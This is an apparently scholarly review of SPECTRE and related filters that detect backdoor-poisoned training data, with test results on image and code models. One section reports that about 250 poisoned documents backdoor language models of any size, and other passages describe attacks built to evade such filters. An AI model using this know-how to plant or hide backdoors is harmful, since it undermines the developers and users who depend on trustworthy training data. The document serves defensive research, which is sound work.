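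This score gives the top m directions equal weight and ignores the others. In the 100-dimensional example above, m = 2 would put either group of poisoned examples 17.5 standard deviations above the clean average, a larger separation than QUE gives for the second group. But m = 1 misses that group, and the separation falls to 7.8 at m = 10 and 3.5 at m = 50. QUE is less sensitive to a wrong guess because its weights adapt to the variances.

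Le and colleagues tested seven values of m on two newer code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, trained to summarise Python functions. They used three types of trigger and deleted either 10% or 15% of the data. The table gives the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Poison rate | m = 1, 2 or 3 | m = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
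| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

Le and colleagues conclude that many directions are best at low poison rates and few at high ones. The claim about low rates is well supported, but the claim about high rates is not, because the intervals at 5% and 10% overlap almost completely. The filter also had a much easier task at the 1% rate, where it could delete at least ten times as many examples as were poisoned.

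The result at 1% seems to contradict Hayase and colleagues, who found that weak signatures occupy few directions. The results probably differ because Le and colleagues didn't whiten the features, so a score may have to include many directions to reach the one that separates the poisons.

In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, results were also better with more directions at a 1% poison rate. Raising m from 10 to 50, along with changing other settings, cut the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for one trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but left it at 100% for the third. These round percentages suggest that the test had very few cases.

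Le and colleagues also asked which easily computed measure best predicts whether a backdoor survives retraining. The usual measure, the share of poisons removed, had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. This fits the earlier evidence that a backdoor depends on how many poisons are left. But both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so although researchers can use them to compare scores, they can't guide a user's choice of m or α for a suspect data set.

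## Deciding which class to filter and how many examples to remove

QUE scores rank the images in a class from most to least suspicious, but they don't determine which of the ten classes to filter or how many images to remove. In SPECTRE, both choices depend on the poison rate ε, which the user has to supply. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true rate in their experiments, but in practice a user would have to guess it.

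### What a wrong guess costs

The robust estimator uses ε to determine its stopping threshold and how many examples the tail of the data may hold. After scoring, SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons. This factor comes from Tran and colleagues, but neither paper derives it. Tran and colleagues treat ε as an upper bound on the poisons rather than an estimate.

Suppose the "deer" group has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned truck images. The table compares three guesses. The mean filter uses the threshold from the published code, 1 + 3ε log(1/ε). The covariance filter's threshold includes an unknown constant, which is set to 1 here.

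| Poisons assumed | Mean filter stops below | Covariance filter stops below | Images deleted | Poisons left, at least | Clean deer deleted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.27 | 2.67 | 187 | 63 | 0 |
| 250 | 1.43 | 2.88 | 375 | 0 | 125 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 3.05 | 750 | 0 | 500 |

The thresholds hardly change, and poisoned examples six standard deviations out raise the two variances to about 2.7 and 5, well above all three pairs of thresholds. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two should therefore do little harm to the estimator, but the error matters much more when choosing how many examples to delete.

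If the user assumes 125 poisons, even a perfect ranking leaves 63 poisoned trucks in the training set. With no defence, 62 poisons gave an attack success rate of 33.1% with the single-pixel trigger and 74.4% with a faint wave pattern laid over the whole image. The factor of 1.5 does protect against smaller underestimates, since any guess of 167 or more would delete at least 250 images.

Setting the assumed number of poisoned images to 500 removes a tenth of the clean deer images. On CIFAR-10, this is still the less harmful mistake, because losing a few hundred images barely reduces accuracy.

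### The sensitivity test

Hayase and colleagues checked the deletion rule on three pixel attacks: one-way with 500 poisons, two-way with 250 and three-way with 125. They varied the number of deleted images from zero to twice the number of poisons. The share of poisons removed rose until the number of deletions equalled the number of poisons, then stayed nearly flat. The top of the ranking was therefore almost all poison. Hayase and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE isn't very sensitive to the factor 1.5.

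The test varied only the last step, and the estimator still had the correct ε. The test also provides little evidence about the two bad guesses above. Assuming 125 means deleting 0.75 times the true number, which is on the steep part of the curve, where almost every skipped deletion leaves a poisoned example in the data. Assuming 500 means deleting three times the true number, which is outside the range tested.

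Le and colleagues consider it impractical to assume the poison rate is known, so they delete a fixed share of the data. Across their attacks on code models, with poison rates from 1% to 10%, the average attack success rate after filtering was 78.4% when they deleted 10% of the data and 67.3% when they deleted 15%. Deleting more usually helped, but in some scenarios deleting 10% worked better.

Their results also suggest a way to measure the rate. Every poisoned example in their data had the same fixed sentence as its summary, and they scored the models with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. Backdoored models scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on test data with 1% poison than on clean test data, and 7 to 8.5 points higher with 10% poison. A model that got every poisoned example exactly right and scored about 18 on the rest would gain 0.82 points for each percent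 of poison, which roughly matches these results. But the comparison requires a clean test set, which the user in the running example doesn't have.

### Stopping without a poison rate

The simplest substitute for ε is a generous upper bound, which increases the error bound for the mean only a little. With constants set to 1, the Gaussian error bound ε√log(1/ε) is 0.08 standard deviations of the clean data at the true rate and 0.14 if the user assumes 500 poisons.

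Another option is to delete examples until the largest variance is about what it would be in clean data, which requires knowing roughly what the clean variance is. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) describes a filter that deletes one randomly chosen example at a time until the top eigenvalue is below 18 times a known bound on the clean variance. An adaptive version tries a series of bounds, each double the last. The factor of 18 is tight enough for estimating a mean but far too loose for removing poisons. After whitening, 250 poisons among 5,000 deer could lie 19 standard deviations from the clean mean without the filter removing any of them.

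A tighter threshold would allow only for sampling error, about 1.2 for 50 dimensions and 5,000 examples. If the filter stops there, fewer than 30 poisons can remain six standard deviations from the mean. But one heavy-tailed direction in the clean features would keep the variance above 1.2, and the filter would keep deleting clean deer examples. Anderson and Phillips saw the filters they tested do this when the threshold was too low.

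*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via $\ell_0$ Minimization* (2020) replaces the corruption level with an error tolerance that the user picks. The number of examples the method needs then depends on that tolerance and doesn't grow without bound as the poison rate approaches zero.

The user can also sort the scores and look for a gap. Suppose the filter has found the right direction and the clean and poisoned groups are both Gaussian. With 250 poisons six standard deviations out, about 214 images lie between 2 and 3 standard deviations from the clean mean, 19 between 3 and 4, 34 between 4 and 5, and 85 between 5 and 6, so the user can cut at the dip between 3 and 4. If the poisons are only four standard deviations out, the counts in the same ranges are 248, 99, 86 and 34, and there is no dip. A clean subtype can also produce a gap, and an attacker can fill one by varying the strength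 of the trigger.

### Searching over poison rates

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, turn any robust estimator that needs ε into one that doesn't. They assume that the estimator, when told a rate β at least as high as the true one, returns an answer within a known distance f(β) of the truth. Below the true rate, the answer can be anything. The method works as follows:

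1. Choose a grid of rates, for example 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%.
2. Run the estimator once for each rate β and call the result x_β.
3. Call a rate β acceptable if, for every higher rate β′ on the grid, x_β and x_β′ are at most f(β) + f(β′) apart.
4. Return the estimate for the lowest acceptable rate.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let α be the lowest rate on the grid that is at least the true rate. For every grid rate γ ≥ α, the estimate x_γ is within f(γ) of the truth, so any two of these estimates are close enough to pass the test in step 3. Hence α is acceptable, and the chosen rate β̂ is no higher than α. Because β̂ passed its test against α, its estimate is within f(β̂) + f(α) ≤ 2f(α) of x_α. Since x_α is within f(α) of the truth, the total error is at most 3f(α).

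With 250 trucks, the true rate is 4.8%, so α is 5%. Using the Gaussian bound for f, again with constants set to 1, the search guarantees an error of at most 0.26 standard deviations. A finer grid, with each rate 1.1 times the next, takes about 33 runs to get from 20% down to 1%. Jain and colleagues also give a rule that reduces the factor from 3 to 2, which they prove is the best possible. But the rule requires finding a point common to several balls, which can be hard to compute.

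The search finds a good mean, but β̂ can be far below the true poison rate. If half the trucks lie six standard deviations to one side of the deer and half to the other, they don't shift the mean. All five runs can then return nearly the same answer, and the search picks 1.25%. A user who took that as the poison rate would delete about 98 images and leave at least 150 trucks. The proof requires only that a low β̂ didn't harm the estimate of the mean, so β̂ doesn't have to be close to the true rate.

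No method can recover ε in general. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out that Huber contamination puts no restriction on the contaminating distribution, so the data don't determine ε. If the poisons look exactly like clean deer, a group with 5% poison has the same distribution as a group with none.

This also prevents the user from knowing how accurate the estimated mean is. For one Gaussian feature with a known ε, the best confidence interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. If the user knows only that ε is at most 5%, Luo and Gao prove that the best length is of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). With constants set to 1, these lengths are 0.014 and 0.34 for 5,000 images with no poison. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to d features, replacing log n with log(n/d), and gives evidence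 that fast algorithms produce even longer intervals. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) shows that not knowing ε makes intervals much longer even against a weaker adversary who can shift the means of some examples but not their noise, and that the increase is larger when the variance is also unknown.

An unknown variance also limits the search. Jain and colleagues consider data with 90% of the points at one spot and 10% at another. Either the clean data have no variance and the 10% are corrupt, or every point is clean and the distribution has a rare second value. No estimator can achieve the usual error in both cases. Assuming that the clean data are Gaussian removes the ambiguity, because a Gaussian has no second cluster.

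### Finding the target class

Hayase and colleagues use the mean QUE score to choose both k and the class to filter. They run the filter on each class for every k, record the highest mean score in each class, and filter only the class with the highest of these scores. This method picked the right class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time without a defence. Trying every k up to 100 on ten classes would take 1,000 runs of the filter, and searching over poison rates as well would multiply that number.

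The rule always returns exactly one class, even if the data contain no poison. In that case, a user who assumed 250 poisoned images would delete 375 clean images from the returned class. If the attacker has poisoned two classes, the rule leaves one of them unfiltered, so its backdoor remains.

A minimum score for filtering would help in the first case, but it is hard to set because the target class's score varies so much between attacks. In Hayase and colleagues' plots, it is roughly 100 under an attack with 500 distorted deer images and roughly 3 under a three-way pixel attack with 125 truck images. Comparing classes within the same network is more useful than using a fixed number. The user could filter every class that scores clearly higher than the rest, retrain and check again, though this fails if the attacker has poisoned most of the classes.

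Tran and colleagues avoid the choice by filtering every class. At an assumed 250 poisons per class, this deletes 3,750 images, or 7.5% of the data, and it works the same way whether the attacker has poisoned no class, one or several. The networks they retrained after filtering reached 92% to 93% accuracy on clean images, about the same as a network trained on clean data. Filtering every class seems the safer policy for a data set of this size, but it is harder to justify when classes have only a few hundred images.

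### When the data grow and the number of poisons doesn't

An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned examples however large the data set is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

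Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

These rates are a serious problem for a filter that looks for excess variance, because that excess is proportional to ε. The table assumes 250 poisons, 50 whitened dimensions and Gaussian features. The last row uses the number of documents the largest model's training set would contain if they were as long as the poisoned ones.

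| Examples | Variance added by poisons 6 standard deviations out | Amount chance adds to the largest variance | Separation at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 1.63 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 0.009 | 0.014 | 7.5 |
| 155 million | 0.00006 | 0.0011 | 27 |

The separation in the last column grows only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so sampling error alone would not prevent detection. The condition of Tran and colleagues, which assumes only bounded variance, requires a much larger separation of 49 standard deviations at 100,000 examples and about 1,900 at 155 million. Real features are also not exactly Gaussian. A web corpus must contain many natural groups of 250 similar documents, and each group can add as much variance as the poisons do. A 1% error in the whitening would already hide the signal at a million examples.

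One advantage of a tiny ε is that the poisons can no longer distort the covariance. The ordinary estimate is then nearly as good as a robust one, and the user can look for individually unusual documents. Suppose the user deletes the 1.5% of documents with the greatest whitened length. If the features were Gaussian, this would catch about three quarters of poisons six standard deviations out, however many there were. About 60 of the 250 poisons would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. The filter would also delete 2.3 million clean documents, which may be acceptable for a corpus of 155 million. If the features are heavy-tailed, however, unusual clean documents could make up the whole 1.5%.

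Grouping the data can raise ε again. The 250 trucks are 0.5% of CIFAR-10 but 4.8% of the images labelled "deer". Pretraining documents have no such labels, so the user would have to group them by topic or source and hope that the poisons fall in the same group. Fine-tuning data are easier to divide, but poisons can make up too much of a group. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that the model should refuse, so half of the harmful requests in their data were poisoned, and no robust estimator can identify which half is clean.

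## SPECTRE from start to finish and its test results

The earlier sections described the parts of SPECTRE one at a time. This is the whole algorithm of Hayase and colleagues, which starts from the suspect images and an assumed number of poisons:

1. Train a network on all the suspect images.
2. Record each image's activations at a middle layer and group the vectors by label.
3. For one label, subtract the group's mean and compute the top principal components, up to a chosen maximum (about 100 in the published plots).
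4. Pick a number k and keep each vector's coordinates along the first k components.
5. Subtract the vectors in pairs and run the covariance filter on the differences to get Σ̂.
6. Whiten the unpaired vectors with Σ̂, run the mean filter on them, and convert the result back to the original units to get μ̂.
7. Subtract μ̂ from every vector and multiply by Σ̂^(−1/2).
8. Compute QUE scores with α = 4 and mark the highest, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
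9. Compute the covariance of the unmarked vectors, whiten the whole group with it and record the mean QUE score.
10. Repeat steps 4 to 9 for every k and steps 3 to 9 for every label, and keep the label and k with the highest mean score.
11. Delete the images marked for that label and k, discard the network and train a new one on the rest.

The user sets the assumed number of poisons, the largest k to try, α and the deletion factor of 1.5. Hayase and colleagues never changed the last two in their main tests. The covariance filter also contains constants that the proof only requires to be large enough, so anyone implementing SPECTRE from the paper has to tune them or take them from the released code.

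### The original tests

Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network (ResNet-32) on CIFAR-10, with the usual random flips and shifts of the training images. They tested three families of attack:

- **Pixel attacks** mark each poisoned image with one coloured pixel, in the one-way, two-way and three-way forms described earlier.
- **Periodic attacks** add a faint wave pattern to the whole image, and the two-way version uses a horizontal and a vertical wave.
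- **Label-consistent attacks** use real pictures of deer, so the label is correct. The attacker distorts each picture to make it harder to classify and puts a small black-and-white patch in every corner. The distortion is either one of two kinds of small adversarial change (ℓ2 and ℓ∞, named after the way they limit its size) or a blend made by an image-generating network (GAN).

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with two other filters. The PCA filter is the plain spectral filter of Tran and colleagues. The clustering filter splits the vectors of a class into two groups and deletes images from one of them. Hayase and colleagues specified for this filter which group had the larger share of poisons, an advantage no real user would have. Each of the three filters deleted 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons.

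The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Attack | Poisons | No defence | PCA | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Two-way pixel | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
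| Three-way pixel | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| One-way periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Two-way periodic | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

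The PCA filter stopped only the largest one-way pixel attack, and clustering stopped none. SPECTRE stopped all fifteen.

Single entries in the table are noisy because Hayase and colleagues trained one network per poisoned data set and retrained once per defence. Under the three-way pixel attack with 250 poisons, the PCA filter removed no poisons, yet the success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7% after retraining. Under the one-way attack with 125 poisons, it also removed none, and the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Chance seems a better explanation for that rise than the loss of clean images, which Hayase and colleagues blame, because deleting 187 clean images only raises the poison rate from 2.4% to 2.5%. Chance can't explain SPECTRE's column, where no entry exceeds 0.4%.

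For the label-consistent attacks they counted the poisons removed and didn't retrain.

| Distortion | Poisons | Success with no defence | Removed by PCA | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
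| | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

In these tests, SPECTRE stopped removing poisons at about the point where there were too few for the network to learn the trigger. With 15 poisons, it removed none in any of the eight attacks, but none of those attacks succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. With 31 poisons, the results varied. The strongest attack of that size, the one-way periodic attack, succeeded 31.8% of the time with no defence. SPECTRE removed 28 of its 31 poisons, and the rate fell to 0.3%.

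### What the robust covariance adds

Hayase and colleagues tested which parts of SPECTRE matter by running it without whitening and then with ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of the whole group. Both versions kept the automatic choice of k and the QUE scores. Each cell gives the number of poisons removed when the attacker added 500, 250 and 125.

| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
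|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pixel | 471, 131, 0 | 471, 203, 51 | 500, 249, 124 |
| Three-way pixel | 153, 0, 0 | 336, 119, 37 | 490, 245, 123 |
| One-way periodic | 19, 2, 0 | 421, 105, 67 | 493, 248, 124 |
| Two-way periodic | 457, 10, 0 | 407, 115, 0 | 493, 248, 124 |
| Label-consistent, ℓ2 | 500, 250, 1 | 500, 250, 125 | 500, 250, 125 |
| Label-consistent, GAN | 500, 246, 79 | 500, 239, 124 | 500, 250, 125 |

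Over the pixel and periodic attacks combined, the filter removed 36% of the poisons without whitening, 67% with ordinary whitening and 99% with robust whitening. The difference between the two kinds of whitening was largest for the two-way periodic attack with 125 poisons, where the filter removed none with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. On the label-consistent attacks, the filter was already nearly perfect with ordinary whitening.

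Ordinary whitening makes the scores less effective, as well as the distances. It sets the variance to 1 in every direction, so the QUE score gives no direction more weight than another and measures little more than length. The poisons can then be detected only by their length, which is hard when they differ from the deer in only a few directions.

The ablation doesn't show whether the user needs this particular covariance filter, because Hayase and colleagues didn't try a simpler robust estimate, such as one that trims the most distant examples and recomputes. At poison rates of a few percent, that might recover much of the gain.

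### Other pairs of classes

All those tests had "deer" as the target class, and the pixel and periodic attacks all used pictures of trucks. Hayase and colleagues also ran one-way and three-way pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes, where SPECTRE's results were more mixed.

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisons in one-way attacks on every pair, at least 493 when there were 500 and at least 118 when there were 125. It did worse against three-way attacks, removing between 300 and 498 of 500 poisons and between 0 and 122 of 125. On three of the nine pairs, it removed at most one of the 125.

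In four of the 36 tests, the retrained network still put more than 20% of triggered images in the target class:

| Images and false label | Three-way poisons | Removed by SPECTRE | Success with no defence | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes as "truck" | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| Deer as "automobile" | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs as "cat" | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |
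| Frogs as "bird" | 125 | 0 | 20.8% | 21.1% |

In the aeroplane case, SPECTRE caught three quarters of the poisons, but the remaining 126 were about as many as an attacker needs. Any advantage the PCA and clustering filters had in these four cases was within the usual noise from retraining.

### Tests by other researchers

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the most complete independent test of SPECTRE in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They used eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a collection of 39,211 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They poisoned between 0.3% and 5% of all the images, usually close to the smallest share that still gave a strong backdoor. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), ran each experiment three times and gave SPECTRE the true poison rate.

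The attacks include simple patches (BadNet, Trojan), a faint overlaid picture (Blend), label-consistent poisons (CL, SIG), and triggers that differ from image to image (Dynamic, ISSBA, WaNet). The last three attacks in the table are designed to leave less separation between poisoned and clean features. Each arrow goes from the attack success rate before SPECTRE to the rate after it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, poisons removed | CIFAR-10, attack success | GTSRB, poisons removed | GTSRB, attack success |
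|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 100% → 0.8% | 98.4% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Blend | 100% | 93.5% → 2.4% | 98.7% | 98.2% → 14.6% |
| Trojan | 100% | 99.9% → 1.7% | 100% | 100% → 0.1% |
| CL | 100% | 99.8% → 1.6% | not tested | |
| SIG | 99.0% | 80.2% → 0.8% | 39.1% | 52.9% → 35.2% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 99.3% → 4.8% | 98.3% | 100% → 1.1% |
| ISSBA | 92.8% | 100% → 1.5% | not tested | |
| WaNet | 88.7% | 93.9% → 2.7% | 0% | 70.0% → 75.9% |
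| TaCT | 100% | 99.6% → 1.0% | 0% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 77.8% | 100% → 1.1% | 0% | 53.4% → 52.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 90.2% | 84.8% → 3.9% | 0% | 93.9% → 93.4% |

On CIFAR-10, these results strongly confirm the original ones, with a different network and mostly different attacks. SPECTRE stopped all eleven attacks, while the plain spectral filter brought the success rate below 20% for only five.

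The false positive rate, the share of clean images deleted, was 2.0% in eight of the eleven CIFAR-10 tests. It rose to 13.3% for SIG and 22.7% for WaNet, whose retrained networks lost 4 to 6 points of accuracy. These losses come mainly from how Qi and colleagues set up the filter. They filtered the most suspicious half of the classes, rather than only the most suspicious one, and deleted 1.5 times the total number of poisons from each. With 150 poisons, the filter deleted 225 images from each of five classes, or 1,125 in all, so at least 975 of them were clean however good the ranking was. The same settings deleted 7.5% of an unpoisoned data set, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.0%.

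On GTSRB, however, SPECTRE failed in five of nine attacks. In four of those five, it removed no poisoned samples in any of the three runs. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the separation between poisoned and clean features, which varies between data sets.

That can't fully explain the TaCT result, because the plain spectral filter, which ran on every class, removed 98.7% of the same poisons. Even a poor ranking of the samples would have caught some poisons by luck, since the filter may delete up to half of a class. Most likely, SPECTRE never filtered the target class, because the mean QUE score ranked it in the lower half of the classes. GTSRB's classes vary greatly in size, and sampling error raises the largest variances in small classes, so small clean classes may have outranked the poisoned one.

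The WaNet failure may have a second cause. The poisoned images, at 5% of the data, number about 1,960, while an average GTSRB class has about 900 images. Unless the target class was unusually large, the poisoned images outnumbered its clean ones, and a robust estimator would then treat the poisoned images as the normal data.

The plain filter stopped six attacks on GTSRB, while SPECTRE stopped four. But the plain filter deleted between 18% and 50% of the clean images, so the comparison mostly favours filtering every class over using a rule to pick a few. Neither is a good option for a user with classes this small.

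*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports similarly mixed results in other tests. SPECTRE removed almost all the poisons of six standard attacks and little clean data. But two attacks designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean data still had success rates above 20% against SPECTRE and three other filters that rely on that separation.

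Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend look much better than that, and the network may be the reason. They found that Adap-Blend leaves a far clearer separation in a standard ResNet-18 than in a ResNet-20 with about a fortieth of the parameters. The user chooses the network that extracts the features, so trying a larger one is an easy precaution.

Qi and colleagues' method, confusion training, did better than SPECTRE on GTSRB. It trains a network on the suspect data and on clean images given random wrong labels. The wrong labels stop the network from learning the ordinary classes, but it can still learn the trigger, so the method flags the training images whose assigned labels the network still predicts. In all twenty tests, it removed at least 94% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones.

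Confusion training needs about 2,000 images that the user knows to be clean, though, and the user in the running example has none. It sometimes deleted more than 20% of the clean data when it had only 250 such images. In the balanced-class tests of *RPP* (2026), which cover ten attacks, it caught only 22.1% of the poisons from one attack, and the plain spectral filter caught 12.1%.

### A collapse at 50% poison

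Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, cites SPECTRE but leaves testing it to future work. Tamang scored examples with the plain spectral method, without whitening, on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays in two classes. The attacker put a white square on 1%, 5% or 10% of all training images and gave them the target label. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, and the spectral score's AUC was 0.545, barely better than guessing.

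That figure needs two corrections before it can be used as evidence against spectral filters. The first is needed because Tamang replaced each score with its percentile within its class and then pooled the classes to compute AUC. Every class, poisoned or not, then has the same share of images in its top tenth, so even a filter that ranks every poisoned image above every clean image in the same class can't reach an AUC of 1. The last column below gives the highest AUC such a filter could reach, calculated from the class sizes.

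| Data | Poisons among all images | Poisons in the target class | AUC measured | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The plain filter ranked the poisons almost perfectly on the X-rays. The apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes from the percentiles. On CIFAR-10, the filter did slightly worse than it could have at the two lower rates.

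The collapse in the last row is real and follows from the poison rate. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 10% of all the images is as many as the target class already contains, which makes ε 0.5. The failure of the spectral score, which Tamang calls unexplained, follows from the distances behind the covariance formula. The group's mean is ε‖Δ‖ from the clean centre and (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. At ε = 0.5 these distances are equal, so a score based on squared distance from the mean doesn't distinguish the two groups, however far apart they are.

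Robust whitening wouldn't help, because no robust estimator can identify which half of a class is clean. A user could still notice that the class had doubled in size, or could split it into two clusters and look at some images from each.

### Running cost and the need to train twice

Hayase and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours to train and retrain all the networks and about 200 CPU-core hours to run all the defences. They estimate that the experiments used 28 kilowatt-hours of electricity in total.

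For a single data set, the first training run takes up most of the time needed to find the poisons. Qi and colleagues timed the plain spectral filter, including that run, at 77 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 41 minutes for GTSRB on one graphics card that was already a few years old. Confusion training took 150 and 93 minutes. SPECTRE needs the same training run as the plain filter, plus the search over k and the classes, which runs on ordinary processors. Training the final network takes additional time.

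The network used for cleaning doesn't have to be the same size as the one trained afterward. Qi and colleagues cleaned a poisoned copy of ImageNet with a ResNet-18, then trained a much larger vision transformer on the remaining images. The transformer's accuracy was about 81%, compared with 67% for the ResNet-18, and the attacks no longer worked. They used confusion training for the cleaning, but SPECTRE also just produces a list of images to delete, so its users can likewise clean with a small network and train a larger one. The small network does have to learn the trigger well enough to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

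SPECTRE's need to know the poison rate has drawn more criticism than the amount of computation it requires. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, count this need among the often unrealistic assumptions of earlier defences. Their method clusters the data in each class without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It then takes the difference between a cluster's centre and the centre of known clean images of that class, and adds it to the features of clean images from other classes. If the model then assigns most of those images to the cluster's class, the cluster is probably poisoned. The method doesn't need the poison rate but, like confusion training, it requires some trusted images.

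*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works without the poison rate, trusted images or a first training run. It filters collections of images paired with text, such as captions. It computes features with public, pretrained encoders and looks for examples whose neighbours among the images don't match their neighbours among the texts, and for phrases that recur suspiciously often. It then ranks the examples in five ways and removes a group that several rankings agree on, choosing the group's size by how sharply the agreement drops.

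Over 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The competing filter that caught the most poisons removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean examples. SPECTRE wasn't among the ten methods compared, so this test doesn't show whether it is better or worse than TraceGuard. SPECTRE also searches class by class, and there is no obvious way to do that when examples have captions instead of labels.

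TraceGuard has weaknesses similar to SPECTRE's. It removed between 5% and 20% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets. For one attack, it missed the poisons at all four poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. An attacker who knew the method could reduce the share of poisons it caught to 12.7% while keeping some of the attack's effect.

Removing most of the poisons also didn't always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91.3% of them, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, slightly higher than with no defence. When Li and colleagues deleted only the poisons TraceGuard had detected, the rate was still 79.0%. It fell to 1.6% when they deleted every poison.

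## What can be proved about the poisons that remain

Tests show how many poisons SPECTRE left behind in particular attacks. A proof could also cover attacks nobody has tried. But most of the theorems behind the filter concern the accuracy of the estimated mean and covariance, and they hold even if every poison stays in the data.

### Accurate estimates with every poison still in place

The mean filter stops once the largest variance is below a threshold. In the code that Diakonikolas and colleagues released in 2017, the threshold is 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.45 at ε = 0.05. If the largest variance is below the threshold at the start, the code returns the ordinary mean and deletes nothing.

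Suppose the data are already whitened and the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples but are centred ρ standard deviations from the clean mean. The poisons raise the largest variance to 1 + 0.0475ρ², which stays below 1.45 when ρ is under 3.1. The filter then removes none of them, but they shift the mean by at most 0.05 × 3.1, or about 0.15 standard deviations.

The thresholds in the published proofs allow poisons to remain further out. The filter in the University of Washington's *Efficient filtering from spectral signatures for Gaussian data* (2025) stops when the excess variance is at most Cε log(1/ε), with C at least 11. The filter that assumes only bounded variance stops at 11.

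| Filter | Threshold at ε = 0.05 | Separation at which all poisons can stay | Resulting error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 code | 1.45 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
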